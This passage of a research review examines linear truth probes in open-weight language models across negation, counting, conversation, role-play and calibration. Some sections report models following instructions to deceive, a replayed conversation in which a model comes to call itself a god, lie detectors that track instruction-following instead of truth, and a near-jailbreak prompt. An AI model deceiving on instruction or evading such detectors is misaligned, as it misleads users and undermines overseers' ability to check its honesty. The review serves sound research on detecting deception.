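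Unfinished computation probably does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers and two others close to it. But they had no independent measure of the model's judgements, so their experiment could not show whether the model or the probes were at fault. Later studies have tried to distinguish between these explanations, mostly by examining the activations of other open-weight models.

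### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to a second direction in the activations. They collected statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and negated them. They recorded the activations of Llama 3 8B at layer 12 and approximated each one as a sum:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both forms. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

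"Bhopal is in India" is true and affirmative, so τ = 1 and p = 1, and its activation is μ + t_G + t_P. "Bhopal is not in India" is false and negated, so τ = −1 and p = −1. Since τ·p is still 1, its activation is μ − t_G + t_P, with a different μ because the sentence has a different form. The two sentences lie on opposite sides along t_G and on the same side along t_P. In general, τ·p is 1 whenever the claim would be true without the "not". For these sentences, t_P therefore tracks whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

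This misleads a probe trained only on affirmative statements. If t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), and every activation is measured from its own μ, true affirmative statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). A mass-mean probe trained on these uses the difference between them, (2, 4), as its direction and zero as its threshold. It gives "Bhopal is in India" a reading of 2 + 8 = 10 and labels it "true". The false sentence "Bhopal is not in India" lies at (−1, 2) and gets a reading of −2 + 8 = 6, so the probe labels it "true" as well. The true sentence "Bhopal is not in Japan" lies at (1, −2) and gets a reading of 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe labels it "false". A probe along t_G alone would label all three correctly.

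If the directions t_G and t_P are at right angles, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives a true negated statement a reading proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe therefore reverses true and false for negated statements if t_P is longer, classifies them correctly if t_G is longer, and cannot tell true ones from false ones if the lengths are equal.

Bürger and colleagues learned both directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth. They scored each direction with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement ranks above every true one. Scores along t_G were close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Scores along t_P were close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

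The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But t_G and t_P did not include everything that varied with truth. After the researchers removed both from the activations, a probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on a single subject could easily pick up a feature that varies with truth only in that subject.

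These results show that contradictory readings at this layer do not necessarily mean the model is inconsistent, since the activations also contain a direction that separates true from false statements in the same way for both forms. They do not show which direction the model uses. Bürger and colleagues did not change the activations along either direction and measure the effect on the output, so a model could represent truth along t_G and still base its answers on t_P.

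### A reading that reverses between layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer, using tasks that need different amounts of processing:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Single fact | Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
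| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
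| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

They used four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each task and layer, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token, then tested it on new examples of the same task and on all the other tasks.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on new single facts, starting at layer 4 of 32. On negated facts, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. It consistently gave false negated sentences higher scores than true ones, so swapping its labels would have made it almost perfect on them. In the middle layers the reversal disappeared, and probes trained on affirmative facts also worked well on negated ones.

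The lengths of the two directions explain this change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation associated with truth and t_G for about 10%. These shares are proportional to the squared lengths, so t_P was longer at that layer and the formula predicts a reversal. At layer 12, both directions accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for the larger share and t_P was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the balance Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a stage in the network's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

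A plausible interpretation is that the network first retrieves whether the city is in the country and only later takes the "not" into account. If so, the reversed readings in the early layers correctly describe an intermediate step, but a researcher would be wrong to call that step a judgement of the sentence. The layer-by-layer comparison shows that this model does represent affirmative and negated facts consistently in later layers. It does not show that the model's output depends on that later state, because Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers.

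Their results also show why a probe should be tested on other kinds of sentences besides the kind it was trained on. Probes trained on negated facts classify new negated facts almost perfectly from the early layers. But every sentence in that set contains "not", so a probe can succeed by detecting whether the city is in the country and reversing the result. A probe gives evidence that the network has combined the fact with the negation only if it classifies both affirmative and negated sentences correctly using the same direction and labels.

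### Counting and arithmetic

To check a claim that exactly two of five cities are in Germany, a network has to retrieve five facts, keep a count and compare it with the stated number. In Llama 3.1 8B, truth became readable much later for such statements than for single facts, and less clearly. A probe trained on the five-city task reached an AUROC of about 0.82. On the two-city task, a probe could score almost 1, perhaps because the network can treat "Exactly 2 of these cities are in France" as two facts joined by "and". With three cities, the score fell almost to the five-city level.

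At layer 25, the truth direction also accounted for much less of the variation among activations, falling from 17% for single facts to about 1% for the five-city task. A probe trained on two cities scored only 0.57 on five.

Probes at layer 25 showed a similar decline on arithmetic. They could separate true from false equations with one operation, but did worse with two and worse still with three. Even a probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on those with three. But a probe trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on single, negated and joined facts about cities. It did better on a different subject than on longer equations, so the number of steps seems to matter more than the subject.

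The transferred probes clearly account for part of the failure. A probe trained on five cities scored 0.82 where the probe from two cities scored 0.57, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. The gap between 0.82 and 1 is harder to explain. The model may miscount, store the result in a nonlinear form or at another position, or not have finished counting when it reaches the last token. Poulis and colleagues read only the final token and did not record whether the model could answer these questions, so their design cannot rule out any of these explanations. Their harder statements were also longer, and the length itself may have lowered the scores.

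The limit on counting appeared in all four models. None has more than 9 billion parameters or belongs to the newer type that writes out its reasoning before it answers, so larger models and reasoning models may behave differently.

### "And", "or" and more capable models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that the failure on negations lies in the language models rather than the probes. They used the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

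| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

For the three smaller models, the versions trained for conversation or instructions had the same number of successes. In the more capable models, all four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results, so the choice of probe mattered less than the choice of model. If simple probes can read both forms in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, they cannot be failing in other models only because they are simple.

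But Bao and colleagues tested each model at only one layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P to be about equally strong. A probe trained on affirmative statements should then score close to chance on negated ones, so small differences between topics could push its score above or below 0.5. The same model might have passed on every topic a few layers later. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that judges inconsistently from one that has not finished processing "not" at the chosen layer.

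The criterion for success was also lenient. Bao and colleagues replaced the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained probes on statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the real model. This shows that the probes did not create the separation themselves. But the random network's score of 0.58 would still have met the criterion for negations.

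The researchers also trained probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, all four kinds of probe scored above 0.5 on all six topics for both "and" and "or". They did better on "and" than on "or" for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish words, which may mean that "or" is harder for the model to interpret. Results again improved with more capable models. These results agree with Bürger and colleagues' finding that, at the same layer, adding sentences with "and" and "or" revealed no third truth direction of comparable size.

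However, these scores do not show that a network represents the meanings of "and" and "or". Suppose an activation only records how many of the two parts are true, so the probe reads 2, 1 or 0. With "and", true sentences score 2 and false ones score 1 or 0. With "or", true sentences score 2 or 1 and false ones score 0. Every true sentence ranks above every false one within each set, so both AUROCs are 1.

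The difference appears when one part is true and the other is false. "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" is false, while "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" is true, but a probe that counts true parts would give both a score of 1, so no single threshold could label both correctly. The probe could therefore produce contradictory labels even if the model judged both sentences correctly. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to mix "and" and "or" sentences and compare pairs like this one.

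### When the model's own answers are reversed

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers. It used base models, which are trained only to predict text, and versions of the same models after post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

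Laubrock gave each model 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked whether each was true or false. The answer score compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. Laubrock also applied two linear probes at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network, one trained on other negated statements and the other on simple affirmative ones. The table shows the results for two models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, with Laubrock's scores converted to AUROC.

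| Measure on negated statements | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus, base | Apertus, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe transferred from simple statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Model's answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

In both base models, the probe trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly, while the transferred probe mostly ranked false ones above true ones. OLMo 2's answers only weakly reflected the available information, and Apertus's answers tended to rank the statements backwards. Both base models nearly always gave "False" the higher probability, so the answers' scores depend on how much more likely "False" was for some statements than for others.

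Neither an early reading nor a badly trained probe can explain the reversal in the answers, because a model produces its answer after the last layer and without a probe. Both base models were almost perfect on simple affirmative statements with the same question, so they knew the relevant facts and could use the answer format. At least for this prompt, Apertus's responses to affirmative and negated statements were inconsistent.

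It is less clear whether the base models also represented the negated statements correctly. Laubrock takes the perfect probe scores to mean that the models had combined each fact with the negation. But since every sentence in the set contained "not", the probe could have read whether the city was in the country and reversed the result. The scores show that the models encoded the facts, but not that a single direction marked truth in sentences both with and without "not".

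The transferred probe's reversed readings fit the idea that its direction tracked whether the city and country belonged together. Laubrock suggests that the base models' answers followed this direction, but did not check this for individual statements. This can't fully explain OLMo 2's answers, which were right more than half the time even though the transferred probe was usually wrong.

By contrast, the base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already ranked the negated statements perfectly, so a model can learn to answer such questions from predicting text alone. Post-training did not change Qwen3's score and slightly lowered OLMo 3's. Two Gemma 3 models improved with post-training, but their base versions gave "True" and "False" so little probability that those base scores are less reliable.

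### What fine-tuning changed

To locate the improvement, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other. In Apertus, the fine-tuned model's answers remained almost perfect when its first 8 layers came from the base model. With 12 base layers, the AUROC fell to 0.83, and with 16 to 0.25, about the base model's score. OLMo 2 also lost its improvement between 8 and 16 base layers. The improvement therefore depended mainly on the middle layers, where Poulis and colleagues also saw the reversed readings disappear in a different model.

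Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned version into the base version at selected positions in the prompt. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 activations for the statement's words transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could use these activations without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the negated sentence.

In Apertus, the same intervention transferred at most 23% at any layer. Copying the positions after the statement, which contained the instruction to answer and the word "Answer:", transferred 96% at layer 10. These positions already contained information from the statement, so this result shows where the improvement was stored at that layer but doesn't identify the computation that produced it. The results were similar when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so OLMo 2's changed representation did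 not depend on the question coming first.

Fine-tuning also brought the probe readings closer together. The direction learned from simple statements now ranked most negated statements correctly in OLMo 2 and nearly all in Apertus. In both fine-tuned models, steering the activation at the last position towards the true end of the direction for negated statements made the answer "True" more likely. In the base models, this had no more effect than steering in unrelated directions. Laubrock treats the steering only as a consistency check, but it suggests that fine-tuning made the models' answers depend on an internal state that had previously had little influence on them.

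The training data may explain this. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false among 939,344 conversations, and the data for Apertus contained similar requests, many with negations. Laubrock also tested the effect of such examples directly, but with the task of judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The base version of OLMo 2 contained information that distinguished the two kinds of text, but did not use it in its answers.

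Laubrock fine-tuned this model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The AUROC of its answers on new news texts was 0.42 without the labelled texts and almost 1 with them. The same number of randomly labelled texts gave only 0.54. The small set of correct examples had connected the model's answers to information it already represented, but with this connection the model ranked short chat messages backwards, with an AUROC of 0.34.

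## How conversation and role change what is represented as true

The experiments on negation and counting gave a model one statement at a time, with little or nothing before it. In ordinary use, a statement follows other text, such as a document or a long conversation, and a probe may then give a quite different result for the same sentence. A model's credence in a claim should change when the evidence changes, so a model that marks a claim as false in one conversation and true in another is not necessarily contradicting itself.

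Suppose someone has to judge whether the children in a picture are wet, without seeing the picture. With no information, a credence of 0.5 is reasonable. After they hear that four children in the picture are playing in some water, 0.95 is reasonable. The first number is P(H), the probability of the hypothesis, and the second is P(H given Q), its probability if the premise Q is true. They can differ without any inconsistency, but the axioms of probability connect them:

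P(H) = P(Q) × P(H given Q) + P(not Q) × P(H given not Q)

If a premise Q has a probability of 0.1, and H has a probability of 0.95 given Q and 0.45 given not-Q, then P(H) is 0.095 + 0.405 = 0.5. P(H) is a weighted average of the probabilities of H given Q and given not-Q, so it always lies between them. If learning that Q is true would raise the credence in H, learning that Q is false must lower it. Researchers can check this without knowing the right credence for H.

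Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from the activations and answers of open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Premises that should matter and premises that should not

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth probes respond to premises as they should in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They used Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OLMo 7B, which are much weaker than current models. One set of tests described pictures that the model could not see, including the one of the children in the water. The other set covered school science. One question was whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, and the premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in the northern hemisphere's winter. These premises support "December" and contradict "June".

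The researchers presented each hypothesis after premises that the text called correct, after the same premises called incorrect, and without premises. The table gives average readings for Llama 2 7B from linear probes trained on hypotheses without premises.

| Text before the hypothesis | Science, supported hypothesis | Science, contradicted hypothesis | Pictures, supported hypothesis | Pictures, contradicted hypothesis |
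|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Premises called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Affirmed premises moved the average reading in the right direction on both sets, although the probes were trained without premises. The readings after denied premises are harder to justify. On the science questions, they stayed slightly on the same side of 0.50 as the readings after affirmed premises. This could be reasonable if the model partly discounted the denial, since it may already have evidence from training that New York is in the northern hemisphere. It has no such evidence about an unseen picture, yet denying a description moved the reading slightly further than affirming it did. If the model treats the text as true, these readings cannot be coherent credences, because 0.50 does not lie between 0.67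 and 0.71. The probe may be at fault. Schouten and colleagues note that the wording of a hypothesis in the picture set often gives away its label, and that this probe seems to have learned that cue.

They also scored five kinds of error. One score measures how far a premise moves the reading in the wrong direction. Two others measure how far the reading moves after an unrelated premise, and after a premise whose text they had replaced with random characters. The last two scores concern denied premises and are based on opposite assumptions. One penalises a denied premise for moving the reading the same way as an affirmed one, on the assumption that the model should believe the text. The other penalises any difference between affirming and denying a premise, because the model is assumed to do better by relying on its own view of that premise.

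The researchers divided every score except the first by the effect of the original premise, so a score of 1 means that an irrelevant premise moved the reading as far as the relevant one did. On the science questions, the probe in the table scored 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. Random characters thus typically changed the reading about as much as a relevant premise. The score ignores direction, so these changes may partly cancel out across statements. When the researchers trained a probe on hypotheses with premises before them, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.58.

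So only some changes in a reading reflect evidence. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports slightly better results. Relevant context usually changed the difference between true and false statements more than random context did, though random context still had an effect. Adding context generally moved the two groups further apart.

Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for premises along the truth direction in Llama 2 13B. When they pushed an affirmed premise towards "false", the reading fell by up to about ten percentage points for a hypothesis the premise supported and rose for one it contradicted. The model therefore seems to use its judgement of the premise, at least partly, when it judges the hypothesis. In OLMo, the instruction-tuned version distinguished more sharply between affirmed and denied premises in its later layers than the base version did. The researchers suggest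 that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even those it would otherwise judge false.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

If earlier assertions affect later judgements, a conversation full of false assertions could have a large effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and paired each with "Yes" and then with "No". They recorded the model's activation at the answer word and fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

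They summarised the scores as a margin, like the one that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used, but without dividing by the spread:

margin = sum over questions of (score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer)

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the non-factual answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers now score higher overall. Because the margin uses differences, it does not change if a conversation raises or lowers both scores by the same amount.

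The first test was a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The exchange then gives two examples, one of which places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After this exchange, the margin for unrelated science questions became negative, and Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%.

Two absurd examples had presumably not changed what Gemma represented as true about science. More plausibly, the direction marked which answer was appropriate to give, normally the factual one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by ground truth. The resulting direction separated factual from non-factual answers whether or not the prompt had reversed the model's behaviour, and they used it in later experiments.

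They then replayed two longer conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, which came from earlier research, a user and a model discuss the model's consciousness. In the other, the model begins to describe the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way:

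| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The labels for the consciousness questions are open to dispute because they mark a model's denial of having experiences as factual. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and the reversal was just as plain on those.

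Gemma had not written its side of the consciousness conversation, but the readings reversed in much the same way when the researchers gave it the same user messages and let it reply. The reversal appeared at nearly all layers where they could read factuality reliably. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker effect, and a 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, perhaps because it is worse at using context.

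Stories changed the readings much less than the conversation had. After Gemma had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings for questions about the story's subject barely changed. They changed more after a story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious. False content alone does not seem to be enough to cause a large change. The readings changed most when the earlier text showed the model itself asserting the claims, with no sign that they were fiction.

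### Speaking as Darwin

A role can also come from an instruction instead of a long conversation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each character, they generated false statements that people of the time believed and compared them with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The first group for Darwin included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which refers to a substance physicists once thought filled all space. Both groups are false, so a difference between their readings should come from the role or from how plausible the statements are. Comparing each group's readings before and after the model takes on the role helps separate the two.

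When instructed to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character every time. The researchers then applied a probe trained on ordinary facts to false statements. The readings fell less for claims the character would have believed than for claims the character would have rejected. The difference was 0.86 on the probe's raw scale and had the same sign for all 15 characters. However, the readings for the believed claims stayed close to those for the other falsehoods and did not reach the range of true statements.

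The researchers also trained models to play the characters, and compared them with a model trained on harmful medical advice. Such a model tends to become harmful on other subjects too. The next table gives readings for false claims on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. It also shows how often each version of Llama 3.3 70B defended a false claim after the reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and how often it reasoned from such a claim when answering a later question.

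| Training | Rise in the reading of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on a character's voice and worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows do not all cover the same claims. The first two concern historical beliefs. In the last, the rise was measured on claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the other two figures on a wider range of falsehoods. Even so, the model trained only on answers in character was clearly less committed to what it said. When challenged, it often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. As with implanted facts, further training can change the internal judgement, but training a model to sound like Darwin barely changed it.

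These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. In the chakra conversation, the model had already made claims about chakras in earlier turns, whereas the instruction to be Darwin did not mention the aether. Slocum and colleagues also reversed probe readings with system prompts that contained direct arguments for the false claim. Stating a claim in the context may change the probe's reading of it much more than only implying that the speaker would believe it. No experiment has yet compared the two with the same model, claims and probe.

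Where a statement appears in the conversation may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message, while Lampinen's group read the model's own answers. According to von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Sturgeon's design leaves open whether the model would have made those statements itself. Sturgeon's group repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's turn and found no significant change, but they had still written the statements for the model.

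### False answers in the model's own words

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore had the models write their own false answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 15 roles, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as an ordinary assistant and incorrectly in the role. They placed the correct and incorrect answers after the same role instruction, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the role.

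Many of the eight existing probes failed to separate true answers from false ones. To find out why, the researchers built tests in which truth conflicted with some other property. In one, the user asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer, 13, was in round brackets and a wrong answer was in square ones. In another, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. A third gave the model a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but did not ask the model to express that belief. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. Several seemed to track whether an answer followed instructions or was likely to appear.

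The researchers then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including correct and incorrect answers that conflicted with an instruction. It separated true from false answers best under the roles and passed all three tests. So the models' activations still contain information about which answer they would give as an ordinary assistant, even when they play a role and write the opposite. But the researchers had discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the probe could be tracking ground truth instead of the assistant's view. They also selected the probe for how well it separated the answers, not for how well it predicted what the models would do.

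### Instructions to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" when told to be honest, when told to be deceptive, and when told neither. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly when told to be honest and 10% when told to be deceptive. The larger Llama 3.1 70B followed the deceptive instruction less often, still labelling 60% of them correctly.

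Long's group trained linear probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, taken just before the model replied, to predict the answer each instruction called for. The probes succeeded under all three instructions. This does not show that the internal judgement of truth reversed, because a probe trained only on the deceptive condition could read an unchanged state and reverse the result, as could a probe trained only on negated statements. The group thinks that the factual information survives and that later layers produce the opposite word, but its probes cannot confirm this.

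Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. In Llama, the features under deceptive instructions differed sharply from those under honest ones around layers 10 to 16, while honest and neutral instructions gave nearly the same features. This comparison used averages over sets of statements, which makes it a poor test for a reversal of truth. If a set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, and a model swaps the features it uses for the two, the average stays the same. The change they found must therefore include something else, such as a representation of the instruction to deceive. They did not alter any of these features to see whether the answers changed.

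### Statements about places that do not exist

A role or a story may require a model to treat a statement as true when it is neither true nor false of the real world. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of such statement in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented words that are unlikely to be in any model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

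In one test, the researchers relabelled one of these groups as true, retrained a probe, and counted how many statements it now classified differently. In an earlier version of the study, with sixteen models, relabelling the invented statements changed about 5% of the classifications for cities, 12% for medical treatments and 41% for definitions of words. Relabelling the fictional ones changed about 1%, 1% and 9%. The models' activations were identical throughout, so these numbers show how easily a researcher's choice of labels can change what a probe measures, not that any model changed its judgement.

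In the activations for cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for statements from fiction. This suggests that a model represents "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific" as a different kind of statement from "Surat is in India", which would allow it to treat the first as true within a story without counting it as a fact.

In the second test, which did change the models' input, Dies and colleagues placed 100 fictional or invented statements before a true one and asked whether the true one was true, false or neither. Across 21 models, invented statements generally led to more retractions than fictional ones. In many cases, models stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Some of this may be sensible, since a model that has just read 100 statements about cities that do not exist has some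 reason to doubt the next unfamiliar name.

### What a changed reading could mean

A model whose reading for a claim changes during a conversation may have changed its mind about the world. Alternatively, it may now represent what is true within a story or for a role, while keeping its view of the world elsewhere. Or the direction may have changed its meaning, so that the probe no longer reads truth at all in that context. These explanations predict different results in further tests:

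| Test | The model changed its mind | The reading belongs to a role | The direction changed its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the role without giving new evidence | The reading stays changed | The reading returns | Depends on what had changed the direction |
| Look for the earlier judgement in the same conversation | The model no longer uses it | The model still uses it outside the role | It lies along a different direction |
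| Steer along the original direction | Same effect as before | Changes what the model treats as true in the role | Different effect or none |

Lampinen's group ran something close to the first test. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, Gemma's readings swung back and forth with the speaker. Good arguments from both sides might move a credence a little each time, but would be unlikely to reverse it at every turn. In the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The readings moved a long way back towards the facts, but not all the way. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and has not changed its knowledge in any deeper sense.

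A change of role could reverse a reading without any change in the model's judgement about chakras. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.95 that it is continuing the words of a careful assistant and 0.05 that it is continuing those of a believer in chakras. If the conversation so far contains no evidence about chakras but is 100 times more likely with a believer speaking than with the assistant speaking, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the believer to 5/(5 + 0.95), or about 0.84. A state that represents what the speaker takes to be true would then usually favour the believer's claims.

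The steering results complicate this explanation. Lampinen's group fitted another direction at the point just before the model answers. Pushing activations along it made "Yes" more likely in an empty context and after the consciousness conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation. The reversed margins came from a different direction, and the researchers did not test whether that one influenced Gemma's answers. Its stable readings for general facts suggest that its meaning had not changed altogether, but it could have changed for chakras alone.

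Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues found that after training on harmful medical advice, the best direction for separating true from false was about 55 degrees from the original one, so they trained a new probe for each altered model. One could run a similar check within a conversation by fitting a new probe to ordinary facts on related subjects and testing whether its results on the disputed claims differ from the original probe's.

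Some prompts may actually change what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a prompt that led Google's Gemini to claim to be Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini gave up the claim only when given convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen, or when a prompt came close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training). The paper treats this as a real change of belief. A model has few ways to check which company made it, so accepting the claim in the prompt may be reasonable. However, this evidence comes only from Gemini's answers, and Gemini could give the same answers while playing a persistent role.

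### Whose judgement it is

Two readings contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. A probe might read the statement about the aether as true while a model speaks as Darwin, and as false while the model speaks as an assistant. If both readings are judgements about physics, they are inconsistent and the first is mistaken, but if the first marks what is true according to Darwin, both are correct. Truth in fiction raises the same issue. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats "Peter Pan can fly" as an example of fictional truth, separate from empirical truth.

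This matters for deciding whether a model is lying, since a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Researchers usually establish what a model believes by asking it the same question under a neutral prompt. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses this method to test lie detectors, but warns that a role may lead a model to sincerely believe its false answer, which would then not be a lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's belief as whatever it consistently answers as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they sample five answers to each question to check consistency. By this definition, a false answer given in a role counts as a lie even if it fits the role. They chose the definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can harm a user whatever internal state produced it. It also gives researchers one view per model to compare across conversations. But the assistant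 is itself a role learned in post-training, so the definition picks out the most useful role to treat as the model's own, rather than a judgement that exists apart from all roles.

A model's judgement in the current conversation is probably more useful for predicting what it will write next than its judgement as an assistant in an empty conversation. Gemma answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly when they came first, and none correctly after the conversation.

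## Whether models' probability judgements obey the laws of probability

Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions was 78%. If the model had also given each answer a confidence of 0.78, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because calibration only compares confidence with how often the model is right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a constant confidence like this to show that a calibrated model's confidence scores may give no indication of which answers to trust.

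Calibration does not guarantee coherence either, even on a test that includes the negation of every claim. Suppose a model judges five claims and their negations, so that each pair contains one true sentence and one false one:

| Pair | Credence in the true sentence | Credence in the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 0.2 | 0.2 |

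The model gives 0.8 to five sentences, four of which are true, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which is true. It is therefore perfectly calibrated. But its credences add up to 1.6 in the fourth pair and 0.4 in the fifth, when both sums should be 1 because exactly one sentence in each pair is true. By de Finetti's theorem, other credences for these pairs would score better whichever sentences were true. The model is still calibrated because calibration averages over many statements, and here the two errors cancel out.

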